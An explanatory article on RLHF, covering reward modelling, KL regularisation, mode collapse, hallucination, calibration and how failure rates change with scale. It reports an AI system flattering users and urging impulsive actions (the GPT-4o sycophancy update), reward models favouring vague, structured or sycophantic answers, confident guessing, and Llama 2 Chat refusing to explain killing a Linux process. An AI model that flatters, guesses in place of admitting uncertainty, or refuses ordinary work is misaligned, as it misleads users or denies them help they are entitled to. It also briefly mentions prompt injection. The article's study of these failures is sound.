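# Benign failures, mode collapse and KL regularisation in language models trained with human feedback

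## What is RLHF, and what are the three problems?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used it since.

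Models trained this way are much easier to use than plain text predictors, but they have three problems. They still get some ordinary requests wrong, they tend to give the same few answers when many others would be acceptable, and developers have usually had to keep them close to the original model during training.

### From text prediction to a reward model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A base model has been trained only to predict text, mostly from web pages.

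Given the prompt "Suggest a one-word name for a grey kitten", a base model might continue with "Suggest a one-word name for a black puppy", because lists of similar requests are a common kind of text. Lambert (2025) gives a real example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gave the right name and then produced unrelated fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

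Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model on prompts followed by good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained on some 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the desired behaviour. After SFT, the model answers the kitten prompt with a name. Suppose it answers "Pebble" half the time and "Misty" the other half, both of which are good answers.

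The next step is to collect human comparisons of the model's outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations, because they found that people struggled to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the data are noisy even when labellers are carefully chosen.

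A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Developers usually fit it by the Bradley-Terry rule, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying difference in strength. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

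where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If three labellers in four prefer "Pebble", the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap counts: scores of 1.1 and 0 mean the same as scores of 5.1 and 4.

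The rule discards some information, because a three-to-one preference produces the same gap whether it comes from a mild taste that most people share or a sharp division between two camps. The fitted model also only approximates people's preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, against 72.4% for the groups that had supplied the training data. That accuracy is respectable compared with how often labellers agree with each other, but the models still make enough errors that a poor answer can get a high score.

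### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last step, the language model becomes the policy, written π, which is a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy receives only a score for its own answers at this stage, rather than an answer to copy as in SFT.

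Give "Pebble" a score of 1.1 and "Misty" a score of 0. If the average score were all that counted, the best policy would answer "Pebble" every time, because any mixture of the two averages less than 1.1. It would do so even though a quarter of the labellers liked "Misty" better. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model:

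$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward over the training prompts. The second is the KL penalty, averaged over the same prompts. The number β sets the price of drift, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

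$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that training moves the kitten policy from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of "Pebble". The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for "Pebble" and log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for "Misty". Weighting each log ratio by how often the new policy gives that answer, then adding the results, gives 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 instead, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

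The move to 90/10 raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.99, a gain of 0.44, and incurs a penalty of 0.37 times β. The penalty is only 0.037 at β = 0.1, so the move is worthwhile, but at β = 2 it is 0.74, and the policy would do better to stay where it was.

There are far too many possible answers to sum over, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log ratio from the score of each sampled answer, which gives the same result on average. One of their reasons for the penalty was that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer.

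A related quantity, entropy, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own answers. The 50/50 policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the 90/10 policy has 0.33, and a policy that always gives the same answer has zero. A policy can move far from its reference in KL divergence without losing any entropy. For example, if a policy went from 90/10 to 10/90, its KL divergence from the reference would be 1.76 nats, but its entropy would still be 0.33.

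### DPO, RLVR and pass@k

Later methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, but keeps the reference model and β. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known formula, so DPO can use the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's as the reward in the Bradley-Terry rule. For the kitten prompt, DPO would take the pair with "Pebble" marked as the winner and raise the probability of "Pebble" relative to "Misty".

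Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps RLHF's training loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, their report on a family of openly documented models, and applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the objective can include the same β-weighted KL term, as in *DéjàQ* (2026). Developers still need human preferences, or some substitute for them, when a program can't judge the quality of a response. For example, a program can check that a kitten's name is a single word, but not whether the name is any good.

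Most current models have gone through several of these stages. The Tülu 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process and reports that several developers have recently trained separate specialist models and then merged their skills into one model. A defect in a finished assistant may therefore come from any of several stages.

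Where a program can check answers, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

then average over problems. With ten answers of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The measure bears on variety as well as skill: a model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from a second try.

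### Segerie's list

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post that condensed other people's posts and comments into a list of twenty problems. Most of them concern deception, human oversight or the behaviour of far more capable systems. The first three are more mundane, and Segerie grouped them as existing problems that arise because machine learning systems are not yet robust.

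In his entry on benign failures, the first of the three problems, he observes only that ChatGPT can fail and that it is unclear whether the problem will go away as capabilities grow. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported such failures in InstructGPT, which sometimes ignored instructions, made up facts, gave long hedging answers to simple questions or missed a false premise. Answering the kitten prompt with "Earl Grey" is a benign failure because the user asked for one word.

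The second problem is mode collapse, which Segerie defined as "a drastic bias toward particular completions and patterns" and regarded as an expected result of reinforcement learning. In the kitten example, the model shifts from an even split towards answering "Pebble" every time. No single answer is wrong, so the fault is visible only across many answers.

The third problem is the need for regularisation, meaning some restraint on how far training can move the model. Segerie worried that a policy trained against a reward model can end up far from the policy that real people giving feedback in real time would have produced. Developers use the KL penalty to prevent this, but they have to pick β, and he wrote that the choice "feels arbitrary". He added that leaving out the penalty results in mode collapse, so the penalty is also a partial remedy for his second problem.

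He traced all three mostly to "poor capabilities" and thought they might disappear as models grow larger. He judged benign failures by far the most serious of the three. He expected better engineering and more capable systems to remove them, "but not with high confidence".

Segerie's case for that ranking relied heavily on attacks. He cited prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to override its instructions, and how easily users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards. He was therefore counting users' tricks against the model as benign failures. The rest of this discussion uses the term more narrowly, to mean a wrong or poor answer to an ordinary request, with no attacker and no intent to deceive. Segerie may still have been right to rank these failures first, but his argument about attacks does little to establish it.

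The diagnosis of weak capabilities also fits some of his problems better than others. It is plausible for wrong answers, since a model that knows more and reasons better should give fewer of them. It is partly plausible for regularisation, because a more accurate reward model would leave less room for over-optimisation. It looks doubtful for mode collapse. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward in the kitten example always answers "Pebble", however small the gap in scores, and a more capable model trained on that objective could learn to do this more reliably.

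## Why do RLHF-trained models still fail on ordinary requests?

Many benign failures begin before RLHF, when a base model learns to produce plausible text without learning every fact in it. RLHF removes some of these errors but leaves others, because the reward model doesn't penalise them or because they are too rare to affect the average reward. It also adds new errors when people prefer longer or more agreeable answers to better ones.

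### Errors inherited from text prediction

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, the model gave three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 each invented a title for his doctoral dissertation.

Researchers call a plausible falsehood, such as a wrong birthday, a hallucination. A base model learns from its training text that a date usually follows a question about a birthday. If the person appears rarely or never in that text, the model can't infer the date from other people's birthdays, so it spreads its probability over many dates. Sampling picks one of them, and the answer reads as fluently as one giving Einstein's birthday. The model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as people write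 it in similar text.

Kalai and colleagues proved that errors of this kind follow from ordinary training, even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid answers and random wrong ones, and label an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Then

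$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, err_class is the classifier's error rate on the mixture, and |V| is the number of valid answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at that threshold, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. A birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is only about 0.005. If the classifier can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones, its error rate approaches one half, and the bound implies that nearly all the model's answers are wrong.

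Real training text contains some of the facts, which lowers the bound. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

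The result applies to base models whose probabilities match their training text. It doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore remove these errors in principle.

Weak capabilities cause other inherited errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", although there is only one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Segerie's expectation that better capabilities would remove benign failures fits this case well but the birthday error less well, because reasoning can't recover a fact that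 the model never learned. A search tool can supply the fact, but the model still has to respond appropriately when the search finds nothing.

RLHF reduces some of these errors and causes none of them. For example, base models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from the web, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training (all the training after text prediction) made this less frequent.

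### Errors the reward model misses

A model can still make an error after reinforcement learning if the error never appeared in the answers sampled during training, so training never penalised it, or if the reward model scored it as highly as a good answer.

Both are likely when the training data cover few situations. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, had to extrapolate from the comparisons it was trained on to everything else users might ask. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the reward model imperfectly fits data that imperfectly capture what people want.

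Rare errors also have little effect on the average reward. If a bad failure lowers the reward by 10 points and happens once in 10,000 answers, removing it would raise the average by 0.001. A change of tone that adds 0.01 to the reward for every answer would raise it ten times as much. The policy would produce the failure only about three times if it answered each of about 31,000 training prompts once, the number used for InstructGPT.

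In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how often reward models favour answers that people don't. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions carried the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

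The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People may like structured answers too, so these figures alone don't show a fault. The models disagreed with the human majority least often on structure, in about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than half, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

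The vagueness result is a clear example of a failure that a reward model doesn't penalise. Most of the questions were scientific and called for specific answers, but the reward models often scored a list of broad claims above a concrete explanation. Training a policy on those scores would therefore often reward vaguer answers. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, not policies trained on their scores.

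Part of the bias seems to come from the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had a slight negative correlation with human choices on average (−0.12) but a positive correlation with the reward model's choices (+0.36). A small bias in the data can therefore become much stronger in the reward model.

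Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to include the unwanted feature and trained the reward models on comparisons in which these answers were still rejected. This reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest gains on vagueness and jargon, and barely changed their scores on a general test of reward models. But disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did and the new data made them choose such answers even less often. Developers also have to know about a bias before they can write comparisons against it.

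### Errors that raters reward

Even a perfect reward model would pass on the faults of the people it learned from. For example, according to Lambert, the average user prefers longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy, so answers have grown longer as developers train models to match the average labeller.

For example, in April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Lambert recounts that the model on the site was an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Voters had rewarded this style, but Meta didn't choose it for the version it released, which later ranked far lower.

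The evidence on agreement is mixed. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, so they showed no general preference for it. The reward models chose it at a similar rate. Three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore get more sycophancy.

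The evidence for a bias towards confidence is less direct, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Lambert likewise blames preference data that give too much weight to supportive and confident answers. Such a bias is plausible, since a rater who can't check a fact has to go by how the answer sounds, but neither source isolates confidence the way Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated length.

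Some failures result from what developers asked for. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program, on the grounds that it should not harm living beings. Lambert attributes such refusals to an overly cautious period of development, not to a limit of RLHF, and says they soon faded.

### The GPT-4o episode

The best-documented case of a reward that favoured agreement is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In one conversation that Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

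OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

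Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, as did small trials with real users. However, none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

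The trials with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to rate agreement highly, a model that has learned to agree with them will do better in such trials.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions to make it less sycophantic. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, objected that OpenAI had not promised to stop using binary user ratings as a reward.

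The previous version had the same base model and behaved better, so training on human feedback caused this failure. How much each change contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### Why guessing pays

Training models for human approval can encourage confident errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models also guess because most tests don't reward them for expressing uncertainty.

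Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores better on average than "I don't know".

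A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains 0.5 points on average by answering, but one that is 80% sure loses a full point and should abstain.

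Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The last row below shows the score per 100 questions if one point were deducted for each error.

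| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

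The argument applies most directly to RLVR, where the reward usually follows the same right-or-wrong marking. In RLHF the result depends on the raters, because someone who checks the facts may well prefer "I don't know" to a false date. Benchmarks also affect training indirectly, because developers want high scores and choose their methods accordingly. Kalai and colleagues make a good case that this incentive exists, but they don't measure how many hallucinations it accounts for. The newer model in the table shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing with a small loss of accuracy, without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

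### Loss of calibration

A model could make its errors less harmful by flagging doubtful answers. This requires calibration, meaning that answers given with, for example, 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided the best-known early evidence that RLHF damages calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base model gave to options A to D matched how often those options were correct. After reinforcement learning, the match was much poorer.

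*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) later extended the finding to free-text answers. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They then checked whether that group's answer was correct. In more than 650 experiments on four model families, nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models tuned as assistants were often overconfident.

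To see which stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and the SFT-only version were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained with SFT and then DPO was much worse. The comparison covers only one model lineage, and DPO isn't the full RLHF procedure, but the result is what one would expect from the training objectives.

Suppose answer A is right for 60% of a set of questions and answer B for the other 40%, with nothing to tell the cases apart. Text prediction penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The average penalty is 0.67 if the model gives A and B probabilities of 60/40, and 0.98 if it gives them 90/10, so the model does best to stay calibrated. If the model is instead rewarded with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling at 60/40 earns 0.52 on average, while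 always answering A earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours always answering A. This makes the model right more often, but asking it the same question again no longer shows that it is uncertain.

Calibration can suffer without RLHF too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. The models' most common answer was usually right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy justified.

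Large calibration errors have persisted in later models. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO had a 25-point gap on medical questions. Corrections based on a pre-trained model's confidence reduced these gaps to about 7 and 5 points, without retraining the model.

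Confidence that a model states in words can be harder to repair. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on several tasks, including judging the humour of edited headlines, where its stated confidence was off by 33 points on average. A correction fitted to 1,000 labelled examples reduced that gap to 3 points. But the average squared error of the corrected confidence was still 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would score by always saying "50%". The corrected confidence was therefore right on average but little help in deciding which answers to trust. The paper didn't compare the model with a base model, so we can't tell from this result whether RLHF caused the miscalibration.

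### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a very reliable model will fail many times if enough people use it. A model that fails once in every 10,000 answers will fail about 100,000 times in a billion answers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so two answers per user would have added up to a billion in a week.

Such failures are also hard to find before release. A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure. A developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would still have to recognise it among the good answers.

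Even small error rates matter to a single user when tasks are long. If a model carries out a task in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such tasks without a mistake, it would need to fail on only about one step in 950.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. If a model with the same 99% average failed every step of one task in 100 and no steps of the others, it would complete 99% of its tasks. A model can also recover from a mistake by checking its work, or make several more by building on it. The success rate for single steps is therefore a poor guide to long tasks, which developers have to test from start to finish.

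## Do ordinary failures become rarer as models grow?

On a fixed set of easy questions, larger models usually make fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although very few make none. Whether people run into fewer failures is less clear, because they give better models harder work and more of it.

Suppose an assistant handles a million requests in a year, all of them simple, and gets 5% wrong. Its successor gets only 1% of simple requests wrong, so people start to trust it with harder jobs, and it fails 20% of those. Suppose also that the successor handles 20 million requests, 30% of them hard. These invented figures give the following results.

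| | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on simple requests | 5% | 1% |
| Failure rate on everything people ask | 5% | 6.7% |
| Total failures in a year | 50,000 | 1,340,000 |

The successor is five times as reliable on the old tasks, but its users see failures more often, and the total number of failures is about 27 times as high. Segerie's hope that more capable systems would remove benign failures mainly concerns the first row, which is also the row benchmarks measure. The other two rows depend on what people ask for and how often.

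Complaints don't show whether failures are becoming rarer either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. People could give that answer whether failure rates were rising or falling.

### The 2024 *Nature* study

The best-known challenge to the idea that larger models are more reliable is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2024. They compared models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including versions further trained to follow instructions. They tested the models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and graded the questions by how hard people would find them.

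In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya, a computational linguist not involved in the study, reported that larger, more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers but still made errors at every level of difficulty, including on simple tasks. He added that they less often declined to answer, and so made more serious errors that people failed to notice. Wout Schellaert, who co-wrote the study, concluded in the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that the models were becoming "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view".

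A model can know more than its predecessor and still give more wrong answers if it stops declining questions. For example, an older model might answer 40 questions in 100 correctly, get 20 wrong and decline the other 40, while its successor answers all 100 and gets 65 right. Wrong answers rise from 20 to 35, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly falls from 67% to 65%. Whether the successor is worse depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the older model scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.7 points.

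The specialists praised the study but questioned how widely its results applied. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data scientist, pointed out that anagrams and addition are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for these tasks. Three of the four specialists noted that the study left out newer models, including OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Haya tried an early version of o1 on the paper's example prompts and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

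Zhou and colleagues published a separate document listing dozens of failures by models the paper had not covered, including the same early version of o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Haya's trials and these examples are anecdotal. Together they suggest that newer models avoided some of the earlier failures and repeated others, but they don't give a failure rate.

Later work by the same first author makes the errors look less arbitrary. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it didn't, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success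 about 84% of the time. A question that looks easy to a person may therefore require more of some ability than the model has.

Extra reasoning time changes which questions a model fails as well as how many. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' mistakes on mathematics exam problems with the error rates of a nationwide group of students. With more reasoning, models solved some of the hardest problems they had previously failed, but sometimes did worse elsewhere. How closely a model's failures matched what students found difficult varied between model families.

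### Easy questions without the faulty ones

Old, easy benchmarks are the obvious place to look for ordinary failures, but they contain errors. If a model scores 95%, the missing 5% may be due to the model's mistakes or to errors in the benchmark.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 such benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They removed 26 of the 300 problems sampled from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The average model's errors on that sample fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of its apparent failures were real.

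The table shows error rates on the cleaned questions, averaged over mathematics, logic, tables, reading and common sense.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 70B: 4.02% | 405B: 1.91% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini: 6.88% | GPT-4o (August 2024): 2.40% |
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku: 6.88% | Sonnet (October 2024): 1.08% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash: 6.96% | Pro: 4.16% |
| Mistral | Small: 11.09% | Large: 3.5% |

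The larger model did better in every family. Llama gives the clearest comparison because Meta states the models' sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The best score was 0.75%, from o1 at its highest reasoning setting.

Even so, almost every model made mistakes on almost every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic sets. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and asked what "it" was. Most of the models chose the wrong answer. Newer models weren't always better. o3-mini, released in January 2025, had an error rate of 3.18% at its highest reasoning setting, worse than that of GPT-4o from August 2024. It got 35 of the 164 questions wrong on one reading test.

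A model with a low average error rate can also fail often on one narrow kind of request. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an overall error rate of 1.83%, sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. It worked out that 4,422 students on buses with 6 seats needed 737 buses, then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models got more than 85% of questions wrong when asked which of two events happened second.

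All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the error rates of current models. The scores are better evidence about the effect of size, because the models being compared are from the same generation.

### Separating size from everything else

Between releases, developers change the training data, the post-training and the time a model spends reasoning as well as its size, so we can't use the gap between GPT-4o and o1 to measure the effect of size alone. Comparing several sizes from one family is better but still imperfect, because developers sometimes train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

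The 18-demand study tested 15 models, including several sizes of Llama and several sizes of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old base model with 1.3 billion parameters, to 84% for o1. Size mostly determined how much a model knew, while training to reason step by step brought the clearest gains in logic and mathematics. The birthday and letter-counting errors fit this pattern.

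The largest model in each of these families was only marginally more able than the second largest. This is consistent with the halved error rate in the Llama result above, because the study defined ability as the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time, whereas Vendrow and colleagues counted errors on questions that all the models should get right.

### Declining to answer

The *Nature* study's finding that newer models decline less often has not always held. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

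The same test shows how much declining to answer affects the number of false answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models of similar size, both answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama gave false answers to 30% and declined most of the rest, while Gemma gave false answers to nearly 59%. Accuracy alone would rank them as equals. Some newer benchmarks therefore deduct points for wrong guesses, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is one of these, and it also reports how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

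Larger models don't seem to be better at declining to answer when they should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. They found that scaling helped little, and that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

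Models that often abstain may not be abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which made abstaining the best response. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models.

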